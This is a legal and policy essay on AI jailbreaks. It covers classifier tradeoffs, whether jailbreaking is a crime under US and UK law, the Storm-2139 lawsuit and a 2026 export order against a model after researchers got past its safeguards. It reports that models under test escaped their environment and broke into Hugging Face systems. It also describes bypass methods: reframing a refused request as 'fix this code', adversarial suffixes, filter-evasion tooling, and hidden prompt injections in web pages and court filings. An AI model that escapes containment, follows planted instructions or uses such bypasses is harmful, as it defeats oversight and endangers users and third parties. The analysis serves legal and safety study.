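A developer can nearly always stop a reported jailbreak by making a classifier stricter, but a stricter classifier blocks more legitimate work. Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 after the export order of June 2026, and OpenAI tightened its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the new safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. It also says the new safeguards can inconvenience harmless users, who may retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

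The number of harmless requests blocked for each harmful one stopped depends on three quantities: the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, the share of harmless requests that it blocks by mistake, and how common harmful requests are. The ratio is

(share of harmless requests blocked × number of harmless requests) ÷ (share of harmful requests caught × number of harmful requests).

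Suppose, purely for illustration, that a service receives a million requests a day and 100 of them are harmful.

| | Original classifier | Stricter classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 90% | 99% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 0.5% | 2% |
| Harmful requests stopped per day | 90 | 99 |
| Harmless requests blocked per day | about 5,000 | about 20,000 |
| Harmless requests blocked per harmful one stopped | about 56 | about 202 |

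The average understates the patch's effect on harmless requests. The stricter setting stops nine more harmful requests a day and blocks about 15,000 more harmless ones, or nearly 1,700 for each additional success. That could be worthwhile if the nine would have helped someone make a nerve agent, but unreasonable if they would have produced rude poems. If 10,000 of the million requests were harmful, the stricter classifier would block only two harmless requests for each harmful one it stopped. The patch can therefore be sensible for a service under heavy attack but very hard to justify for one whose users are nearly all honest.

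Blocking legitimate work can also weaken security. OpenAI says its tests suggest GPT-5.6 is better at finding and repairing software flaws than at using them in real attacks. If so, a filter that blocks people who repair software leaves some flaws unrepaired, and attackers can exploit them using other tools. Amer and colleagues argue more generally that withholding permitted information can prevent people from recognizing or remedying a danger.

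A developer can score well on a test that counts only successful jailbreaks by making its model refuse everything. Scale AI's *Fortress* (2025), a benchmark of safeguards, therefore pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one and scores both answers to harmful prompts and refusals of harmless ones as errors.

### Cost of attack as a legal standard

A law that required developers to "fix" every jailbreak would either demand the impossible or let them comply by blocking one wording. Requiring them to make attacks harder is more realistic, and other fields already use standards of this sort. Testing laboratories, for example, rate some safes by how many minutes they resist a burglar with specified tools.

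A safe's rating is useful because it specifies what kind of burglar the safe can resist. An AI standard based on the resources an attack requires would similarly have to specify whether the attacker is a novice with public tools or a team of experts that adapts after each refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol would probably withstand the novice but, judging by the UK institute's results before launch, might not withstand the experts. Vassilev's aim of exceeding attackers' resources cannot serve as the standard by itself, because a government has far more to spend than a lone criminal. Amer and colleagues recommend that rules set a tolerated error rate for a specified pattern of use and a specified adversary. A lawmaker could adopt this almost directly, adding a limit on how much legitimate work the safeguards may block.

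The standard would also need a minimum, since a patch that raised the cost from $58 to $60 would technically comply. FAR.AI's figures can't yet be used to set one, because they omit adaptive attacks and depend on FAR.AI's own tools. A cost of $14,200 would also hardly deter a successful extortion gang. Even a well-chosen minimum would protect the public only partly if it applied only to some developers, because an attacker refused by one model can try another.

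For an individual report, a developer could give the test date and the attack's success rate before and after the patch, both on the original prompt and on new rewordings. A registry could then list the jailbreak as "mitigated" on that date and ask for a new test when the developer replaces the model. The entry would be less reassuring than "fixed", but another tester could check it.

"Fixed" can remain the standard where the harm depends on an agent taking a specific action. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce a ban on listed actions perfectly if it sees every action and can stop each one before it happens. If software prevents an email assistant from sending anything to an outside address, the assistant cannot leak a bank statement that way, however cleverly an attacker words the hidden instruction. The assistant's owner can check that repair as Apache's users checked theirs.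 No such monitor exists for a chatbot that can only answer, because the monitor would have to judge the content of the answer.

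## Whether jailbreaking is a computer crime

Developers cannot patch every jailbreak, so a government might try to deter people from using them. US prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which clearly covers someone who uses a stolen key. It is much less clear that the law covers a paying customer who gets a chatbot to answer a question it should refuse.

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 1986, when the internet had only about 2,000 computers, according to *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025) by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that wants to narrow the statute. The CFAA does not define access "without authorization". It does define exceeding authorized access, though the definition is nearly circular, so EFF's complaint that the statute does not explain its key terms is only partly right.

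Three kinds of offense in section 1030 of title 18 matter for jailbreaks:

- The information offense, in subsection (a)(2), covers people who obtain information by deliberately getting into a computer without authorization, or by exceeding the access they are authorized to have. Exceeding authorized access means using permitted access to obtain or alter "information in the computer" that the person is not entitled to obtain or alter in that way, in the definition quoted by the law firm Gibson Dunn (2021).
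- The transmission offense, in (a)(5)(A), applies to anyone who knowingly sends a program, information, code or command and so intentionally damages a computer without authorization.
- The intrusion offenses, in (a)(5)(B) and (C), apply to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and so causes damage. They do not apply to people who merely exceed the access they have.

Damage means impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. The definition leaves out confidentiality, and courts have mostly held that copying or disclosing information is not damage.

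The information offense requires no damage and no harmful purpose. It is ordinarily a misdemeanor, punishable by up to a year in prison. It becomes a felony if the person acts for profit, acts to further another crime or a civil wrong, or obtains information worth more than $5,000.

### Van Buren and the gates

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a license plate in a police database. The request was an FBI sting. His password was valid, but department policy allowed searches only for police work, and a jury convicted him of exceeding authorized access. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction 6–3 in June 2021. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that a person who is allowed to obtain information for some purposes does not violate the CFAA by obtaining it for a forbidden purpose.

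Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion called the test "a gates-up-or-down inquiry" (quoted in Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*). Under this test, a person either can or cannot access a computer system, and the same applies to certain areas within it. Van Buren was entitled to the access he used, so his reasons for using it did not matter.

The majority worried that the government's reading would make criminals of ordinary people. That reading would have penalized "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", according to the opinion as quoted by the Federalist Society. An employee who read the news on an office computer against company policy could have committed a federal crime. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, thought that the text and ordinary principles of property law supported the government.

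ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* reports that Orin Kerr had urged the justices to count only technological barriers as gates, but that they left the question open. A ban written into a contract might therefore still count as a gate. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had already leaned toward Kerr's view in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2019). According to the legal scholar Sacharoff, the court held that collecting millions of public profiles against LinkedIn's wishes probably did not violate the CFAA, because no password or similar check protected them.

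### Kilovaty's argument

Ido Kilovaty, a law professor at the University of Arkansas, argues that jailbreaking, which he calls "prompt injection", does violate the CFAA. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, reasons as follows:

1. Under *Van Buren*, access is unauthorized if a person gets past a technological gate.
2. Every generative AI system has code that separates permitted content from forbidden content, and that code is a gate.
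3. A user who jailbreaks the system gets past the gate, just as an SQL injection gets past the restrictions on a database.
4. The answer is information obtained from a computer, whether the system had stored it or generated it on the spot.
5. The user acted intentionally, which the wording of the prompt can prove.

For the last step, Kilovaty uses an experiment in which a model refused to write a post encouraging drunk driving. It complied once researchers added a string of letters and symbols that was designed to manipulate it and that nobody would type by accident.

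The essay describes the offense as access without authorization, which fits poorly when a subscriber has permission to use the chatbot. *Hacking Generative AI* (Kilovaty, 2025), the full law review article, instead calls it exceeding authorized access. That fits subscribers better, but it makes it harder to claim that generated answers count. The definition of exceeding authorized access refers to information "in the computer", and a newly written exploit was not there until the user asked for it. A prosecutor could reply that the model's weights already contained the necessary knowledge, or that the answer was in the computer for an instant before the user received it. Neither reply is absurd, but a court would have to stretch the definition's wording to accept either.

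Kilovaty concedes that it is hard to say whether an AI system's restrictions are what Kerr calls a "real barrier" or a "speed bump". He suggests that the law might need a different idea of authorization, based more on the user's state of mind and the kind of content generated. That would be a sensible way to single out dangerous jailbreaks, but his own argument depends on the restrictions being a gate, and this approach would move away from that test.

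He also worries that the felony threshold is based on what information is worth, when what matters is whether it is dangerous. This is less of a problem than he suggests, because an offense can be a felony without meeting that threshold. If an extortionist jailbreaks a model to write malware for an attack, the link to another crime would make the jailbreak a felony.

Kilovaty wants prosecutors to pursue only a limited set of harmful jailbreaks, but his reading of the information offense would not confine them to those cases. If a chatbot's refusal counts as a barrier to access, a subscriber who tricks it into writing a rude poem has committed a misdemeanor and must rely on prosecutors not to bring charges.

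### Where Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar differ

Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar are more cautious in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024). They think there is a reasonable case for treating many such attacks as violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), but that *Van Buren* leaves the matter unsettled for anyone who already has permission to use the model. They call a jailbreak a "direct" prompt injection.

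Their analysis depends on what counts as an "area" of a language model. If the box where users type is one area and the underlying model is another, a user who jailbreaks the model might be using access to the box to get into the model. *Van Buren* offers little help, because its examples of areas are files, folders and databases.

Albert and colleagues find support in the opinion for two readings. Some passages describe a person *entering* an off-limits area. On that reading, a jailbreaker has not entered such an area, because the prompt goes into the same text box as any other. They compare the jailbreaker to a thief who talks through a closed door and tricks someone inside into revealing a secret. Hackers call this social engineering, and it seldom violates the CFAA by itself. Other passages describe a person *obtaining information* from an off-limits area. On that reading, how the information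 got out does not matter, and a safety filter might be enough to make the information off limits.

Kilovaty assumes that a restriction on content closes off an area of the computer, since he treats the code that identifies forbidden answers as a gate to part of the system. Albert and colleagues think a court would have to decide whether it does.

They also suggest that liability would be wider if a model is just a powerful database with no separate areas. Liability seems more likely to be narrower in that case, because a subscriber authorized to access the model would be authorized to access all of it.

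### Whether a refusal is a gate

A model's refusal resembles a gate because it is technological and stops the user from getting something. But the gates described in *Van Buren* are either up or down, while a model may refuse a question four times and answer it on the fifth. A user who typed the same plain question five times would then have the forbidden answer without having bypassed any recognizable barrier. It would be strange if the fifth attempt were a federal crime, and equally strange if the gate existed only for users who phrased the question cleverly.

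Gates also usually separate people who may enter from people who may not. A developer that refuses to give anyone instructions for making a nerve agent has made a rule about what its service will produce. It seems more consistent with the Court's reasoning to treat that as a rule about use, like the policy Van Buren broke.

The case for prosecution would be strongest when a user jailbreaks Fable 5 to get the cyber capabilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted partners, because the company gives those capabilities to some people and withholds them from others. A separate classifier enforces the restriction, and it resembles a password check more than a model's tendency to refuse does. Even then, the user has obtained the work through a service they were allowed to use, without logging in to Mythos 5, the only service through which Anthropic meant to provide it.

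A subscriber who extracts a secret system prompt may be closer to committing the offense than one who gets weapons instructions. The prompt is stored information that its owner has kept from users, so it fits the statutory definition much better, even though the prompt could be entirely harmless.

When a criminal statute remains ambiguous after ordinary interpretation, courts are supposed to prefer the reading that favors the defendant. This rule and the majority's worry about criminalizing commonplace activity make the narrow reading more persuasive, even without any free speech objection. An ordinary jailbreak by a subscriber is probably not an offense under the CFAA, though a court could decide otherwise.

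### A subscriber, a thief and the author of a web page

A subscriber who jailbreaks a chatbot to get instructions for a nerve agent commits an information offense under Kilovaty's argument. Albert and colleagues consider that possible but unsettled. The intrusion offenses do not apply, because the subscriber was authorized to use the service.

The transmission offense requires damage, and a jailbreak that affects only the subscriber's own conversation probably causes none. In *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), another federal appeals court found that a union's flood of calls and emails could amount to damage because it reduced a company's ability to use its systems. Albert and colleagues think that an attack is more likely to count as damage if it disrupts the service or corrupts the model's answers for other people. A user who altered an agent's shared memory could therefore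 be guilty of the offense.

The developer could not easily sue the subscriber either. A civil claim under the CFAA usually requires at least $5,000 in losses, and the Supreme Court indicated in *Van Buren* that these should result from technological harms, such as corrupted files.

A person who uses a stolen key is in a much worse position, because the gate was down and any answer they get from the model, however harmless, completes the information offense. Kilovaty and Albert and colleagues have no reason to disagree about this case, because deciding it doesn't require dividing the model into areas. The thief's jailbreaks might affect the sentence or help prove another crime, but the prosecution doesn't need them to prove unauthorized access.

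Albert and colleagues suggest that the cost of responding to an intruder could be enough for an intrusion offense under (a)(5)(C), even without damage. That seems mistaken, because the current statute requires both damage and loss.

Opening an account under a false name is less clearly a crime than stealing one, because the developer did let the person in. In 2009 a federal judge in Los Angeles threw out the conviction of Lori Drew, whose case involved a fake MySpace profile used to torment a teenager. He ruled that treating a breach of the site's terms as a crime would make the CFAA too vague. Forging papers to join a program that verifies its members' identities would be legally riskier, because the forger defeats that check.

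Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an assistant reading the page for its user follows them and emails her bank statements to the attacker. Khanna argues that the CFAA does not cover this. The attacker never passes through a gate, because the instructions are on the attacker's own page, and the assistant passes through each gate with the user's permission. Albert and colleagues similarly point out that a third party does the accessing without meaning to do anything wrong.

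A person whose instructions cause an AI assistant to read a stranger's mailbox may be criminally liable even though the assistant does the reading. Section 2 of title 18 punishes anyone who willfully causes an act that would be an offense if that person did it directly. Reading the mailbox directly would be an offense, so a prosecutor could treat the assistant as that person's tool. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-spreading program reached many of its victims' computers without further direction from him. Albert and colleagues mention the idea of an innocent user as a conduit but call it a novel theory, which it is for language models, although it is fairly old for other crimes.

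If the hidden text makes the assistant delete the user's files, the deletion also counts as damage, so prosecutors could charge the transmission offense. Whoever wrote the text might object that an English sentence is not a program, information, code or command. In a 2008 hearing over a planned talk on flaws in Boston's transit fare system, a judge suggested that "information" in this list means something technical, like the words around it. But that talk was meant for people, and a sentence written for a machine to carry out looks much more like a command.

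### The Storm-2139 lawsuit

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate forbidden images. The keys gave access to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft rents OpenAI's models to businesses. That December, it sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia. In February 2025, Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four of them, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and called the group Storm-2139. It described the group as made up of creators who built the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users who made the images, many of them sexual images of celebrities.

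Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes how the service allegedly worked. A program called de3u gave users a simple form for requesting pictures from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. A relay server attached a stolen key to each request, passed it to Microsoft and collected the result. The program also tried to stop Microsoft's system from rewriting requests into safer ones. When a filter rejected a request, de3u reported the rejection, which helped users find wording that would get through.

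The complaint makes seven claims, and few of them would suit a case about a jailbreak alone.

| Claim | Main conduct alleged | Fit with a subscriber who only jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA, intrusion causing damage and loss | Entering Microsoft's computers with stolen keys | Poor, since the subscriber has authorization |
| Copyright law, circumventing an access control | Using stolen keys and evading content filters | Possible, through the allegation about filters |
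| Copyright law, supplying circumvention tools | Offering de3u and the relay service | Only if the subscriber distributes a tool |
| Trademark law, false designation of origin | Producing or distributing harmful images with Microsoft's name in their metadata | Only if the output carries a similar mark |
| Racketeering | Running an enterprise through wire fraud and fraud with access credentials | Poor |
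| Trespass to chattels, under Virginia law | Using Microsoft's computers without permission | Weak, since the subscriber may use the service |
| Interference with contracts, under Virginia law | Draining the accounts of paying customers | Poor |

Microsoft's CFAA claim depends on the keys. Microsoft alleges that the computers are closed to the public and that users must authenticate themselves as licensed customers, and it does not separately mention the filters. It also brings the claim against three unnamed users who apparently live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark and do not seem to have generated anything against its rules. If the hacking had consisted of evading the filters, Microsoft would have had no CFAA claim against those three.

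The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. Members then began blaming one another, and some published personal details about Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft said it was preparing criminal referrals in the United States and abroad. It dropped its civil claims against a defendant in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible prosecution.

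Early orders like these do not finally decide a claim. The stolen keys also gave the court enough reason to act without considering whether a paying subscriber would have broken the law by getting an image past a filter. The case would therefore be of little help in prosecuting a subscriber.

### Rulings and enforcement in 2026

As of August 2026, no court had ruled on how the CFAA applies to frontier AI models, according to *AI Gone Rogue*, an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). An executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritize CFAA cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". The order would cover someone who uses a jailbroken model to break into a hospital's network, but it doesn't make the jailbreak itself a crime.

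Cohen and colleagues focus mainly on developers as defendants. In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing with reduced safeguards escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Cohen and colleagues argue that running such a test could be reckless enough for an intrusion offense. But recklessness is enough only for the damage caused. The access must be intentional, and it would be hard to show that OpenAI meant its models to enter Hugging Face's systems.

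In May 2026, a labor court in Parauapebas, Brazil, sanctioned two lawyers for hiding instructions in a petition to manipulate an AI tool that the court used, according to Kilpatrick's *Prompt Injection Hacking*. The instructions were in white text on a white background, so human readers could not see them. The court did not punish the lawyers for a computer crime. A court can discipline lawyers for deceiving it without deciding whether anyone gained unauthorized access to a computer.

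### Copyright law and digital locks

Microsoft's clearest complaint about its filters is under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998, largely to protect films, music and software from copying. Section 1201 forbids circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work, and separately forbids supplying tools for doing so. *A Researcher’s Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) treats section 1201 as a risk distinct from both the CFAA and ordinary copyright law.

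A jailbreak is easy to describe as circumvention, since the statute's definition includes avoiding or bypassing a measure. It is harder to identify a copyrighted work that the safeguard protects. A model's answer is a poor candidate, because US copyright requires a human author. Microsoft instead argues that the programs behind Azure, including the models that filter content, are creative works, and that the defendants gained access to parts of this software that the filters would otherwise have blocked.

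That argument works better for the stolen keys than for the filters. A key is information that a person must supply, with Microsoft's authority, to use the software at all, which closely matches the statute's description of an access control. A filter controls the program's output. A subscriber already has lawful access to the software, which processes a forbidden request whether or not the filter blocks the result. Treating control over output as control over access would turn section 1201 from a protection against copying creative works into a ban on misusing software.

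Federal appeals courts also disagree about whether circumvention must be connected to copyright infringement. The Federal Circuit required a connection in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a case about garage door openers. The Ninth Circuit rejected that requirement in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about a program that played *World of Warcraft* automatically. A jailbreak for weapons instructions usually infringes no copyright, so a developer suing over one would have a much better chance under the Ninth Circuit's approach.

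Microsoft asks for statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of circumvention, which comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million, and for similar damages for supplying tools. Willfully violating section 1201 for commercial advantage or private financial gain is also a crime. If a court accepted Microsoft's theory about filters, people who sell jailbreaks could face prosecution without any dispute over whether a gate was up or down.

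Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses from section 1201's ban on circumvention, on the recommendation of the head of the Copyright Office. Good-faith security research already has an exemption. In the round that ended in October 2024, supporters asked for one covering research into bias and other untrustworthy behavior in generative AI. The Copyright Office recommended against it, and the Librarian agreed. The office concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from account suspensions and other measures taken by the companies that control the models, and that an exemption would not remove those difficulties.

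The refusal left researchers without a clear answer on whether their work violates the section. It did not make jailbreaking illegal, since researchers need an exemption only for work that would otherwise be a violation. Even an exemption could not have authorized anyone to supply tools, because the three-yearly process covers only acts of circumvention. Nor would it have affected liability under the CFAA or stopped a developer from suing for breach of contract, which is why some researchers want companies to promise not to sue.

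### The UK Computer Misuse Act

Britain's main hacking law, the Computer Misuse Act 1990, may fit jailbreaks slightly better than the CFAA does. Under section 1, a person commits an offense by making a computer perform any function in order to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized. Running a program counts as access to it. Authorization depends on whether the person had consent for access "of the kind in question", so a British court does not have to divide a model into areas. A prosecutor could argue that a developer consents to ordinary use of its model but not to its use for getting weapons instructions, and that the user knew this from the model's refusal.

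British cases offer support to both sides. In 1999 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, considered an American Express employee who was allowed to view certain customers' accounts but looked at others. It held that permission to see some data does not extend to other data of the same kind. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent about five million emails to a former employer. The court held that a company that accepts email does not consent to a flood of it meant to disrupt its system. An AI developer could similarly argue that accepting prompts does not mean consenting to those meant to defeat its safeguards.

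*DPP v Bignell* (1997) supports the other side and resembles *Van Buren*. Two police officers obtained information from the police computer for private reasons, and the court found no offense under the Act. The House of Lords later criticized some of the reasoning but thought the result was probably right. A subscriber could argue that a jailbreak is likewise a permitted use of the computer for a forbidden purpose.

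The Act applies more clearly to the author of the web page. Section 1 also covers making a computer perform a function in order to enable unauthorized access, so the prosecution would not have to show that the author personally entered the victim's mailbox. If the hidden text deletes files, section 3 is also relevant, because it prohibits unauthorized acts that impair a computer's operation, even if the person was only reckless about the impairment.

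## The June 2026 export order against Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Amazon researchers got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. The US government responded by using export law against the developer, Anthropic, rather than pursuing the researchers. Anthropic then shut the model off worldwide, three days after releasing it. Officials, the company and outside specialists disagreed about whether what the researchers had done was a jailbreak.

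### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. It had told the government several times that the release was coming and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

On Thursday evening Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, called administration officials about its researchers' report. At least five other companies called that night or the next morning. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). The White House then asked the NSA to help review the findings, and the agency replied that it believed a user could remove Fable 5's guardrails.

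Officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unspecified national security threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (Bloomberg, 2026) quotes it as covering transfers of the models "to any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", wherever located, which included foreign nationals inside the United States and some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. Willison, who had a script trying the model once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

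On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. His second letter gave no exemption for Fable 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30 (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*), and Anthropic restored service the next day.

On June 26, the government allowed Mythos 5 back first, for organizations it had approved, even though that model has far fewer safeguards to bypass than Fable 5. This is odd if the jailbreak was the only concern. Officials evidently trusted a list of vetted users more than they trusted Anthropic's classifiers.

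### The license requirement

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, privately tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. BIS can send such a letter without first proposing a rule or taking public comments. BIS had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, and this was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

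The letter relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a license if there is an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to military intelligence users or uses in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

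As described, neither provision requires the government to show that a safeguard is defective or that bypassing it would give an attacker anything new. The government had to find a risk unacceptable. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick did not explain which military intelligence use he had in mind, and finds it odd that he cited a rule about particular countries in an order that covered foreigners from all of them. Mayer Brown thinks the model's reported abilities give the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it calls a worldwide requirement on that ground unprecedented.

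It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote access to software as outside its rules if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power.

Commerce's best reply is probably that access lets foreign laboratories distill a model. The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers this well by pointing out that the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country excludes object code, the compiled form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

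*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests a different theory. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so a model's answers might count if they helped someone build hacking tools. Under that theory, the quality of the safeguards would at least have mattered legally, because the government would have needed to show what was getting past them. But the letter controlled the models themselves and did not mention particular outputs.

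Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order set aside. The department lifted the controls a week later.

### What the technique produced

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the results. The Amazon researchers' prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

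Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read a copy of the report that Anthropic gave her, and Willison quotes her description of the method. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then turned its output into scripts for testing the patches, by hand and over several steps. Testing a patch usually requires trying to trigger the original flaw, so the same script can also be used to demonstrate an attack.

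Anthropic then tried weaker models on the same material. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 were among those that could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small and fairly old Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no cyber capability unique to Mythos-class models, only routine defensive work.

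These findings are Anthropic's own, and it badly wanted its product back on sale. Even if accurate, they cover only the flaws in Amazon's test code. Known and planted flaws tend to be easy to find, and strong and weak models score the same on an easy test. The comparison doesn't show what Fable 5 would have found if asked to "fix" a large, widely used program with undiscovered flaws, where a Mythos-class model should do better than weaker ones. Another safeguard might well have blocked it at that point. Running the same prompts on harder code would have been more informative than running them on more models.

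Anthropic says that specialists at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That finding would be notable because the same department issued the order, but the account comes from Anthropic, which benefits from it. The finding also would not contradict the NSA, because strong safeguards can still have a gap.

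To fix the problem, Anthropic trained a new classifier while working with the government. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure covers only that technique, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one with the same purpose. Anthropic admits that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

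The repair is also odd because blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. For flaws as simple as Amazon's, a user whose request is blocked may learn much the same thing from Opus 4.8. The classifier would matter more for difficult flaws that only the stronger model can find.

### The officials and their critics

Anthropic told officials that the jailbreak was simple and that other models would do the same work. According to Fortune (2026), the officials did not accept that this made it harmless and maintained that the bypass had unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the problem and refused to fix it. Sacks described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon".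 Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports an underlying worry that these capabilities would reach "people who shouldn't have them".

An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. This explains why officials were indifferent to Anthropic's comparisons. They treated Amazon's report as evidence about Fable 5's barrier, which had a far more capable model behind it than GPT-5.5's did. A failure in that barrier is worrying even if the output it let through was harmless, and it is a good reason to investigate within hours. It is a weaker reason for a worldwide shutdown, because a prompt that gets the model to repair bugs may not help someone who wants it to build a working attack.

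Moussouris rejected the premise, saying that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests and that the result was "not a guardrail bypass". Defenders have to find a flaw, fix it and test the fix, and she argued that a developer cannot remove this capability without making the model worse at fixing flaws. The new classifier's extra false alarms support her last point. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, also argued that the government should lift the ban, in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*.

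Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought that there had been no jailbreak but that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down anyway (*The Once And Future Fable #3*). These views are compatible, because a company can sensibly pause a product for a few days when the government claims an emergency, even if the claim later proves weak. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix or pause the model instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. If so, the order was partly a response to Anthropic's attitude.

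The White House may also have acted because of concerns about Chinese access to Mythos. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one unnamed person as saying that it acted "partly" on suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to the model. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls. Such suspicions would help explain two features of the order that the jailbreak does not. Lutnick included Mythos 5, which was not available to the public and could be misused without a Fable jailbreak, and he cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China. However, he may have chosen that rule only because it was the quickest one available.

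Some critics suspected that the order was motivated by a grudge, since Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over military uses of its models. Sacks denied any connection. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model, according to S&P Global (2026). Those risks could refer to a jailbreak, a Chinese intrusion, or both.

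### Whether harmless output can breach a safeguard

The two sides largely agreed that Fable 5 had refused a request, then done closely related work when the researchers asked in different words. They disagreed about whether a safeguard fails whenever it lets through something its developer set it to block, or only when what it lets through is dangerous.

The gap between those two tests is unusually wide for Fable 5 because its classifiers have a large safety margin. In its June 30 post, Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how far past this margin they reach.

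| Kind of jailbreak | What gets through | Anthropic's view of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Requests inside the safety margin, sometimes ambiguous ones | Very unlikely to be harmful |
| Narrow harmful | A specific harmful behavior and nothing more | Typically low to moderate |
| Universal | A whole class of harmful behaviors | The most concerning kind |

Anthropic put Amazon's technique in the minor category. This was a concession, because its officials had said during the June 12 talks that the finding did not demonstrate any flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. It also slightly weakens Moussouris's claim that nobody bypassed anything. That claim holds only if Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 do this work however the user asked for it, and Anthropic says its safeguards normally block the behavior as a precaution.

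If every departure from the developer's settings counts as a breach, testers can check for one by knowing only what the safeguard should block and whether it did. But this method penalizes caution, because a developer that wanted a clean record could get one by blocking less. If Anthropic had let Fable 5 review code for security issues from the start, Amazon would have had nothing to bypass, and the public would have been no safer.

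Counting only dangerous output removes that incentive, but someone then has to decide what is dangerous, and the developer, who knows most about it, usually has an incentive to say that nothing is. It also fits badly with how security researchers work. They often prove that they can take over a computer by making it do something harmless, such as opening the calculator, and the flaw is still treated as real.

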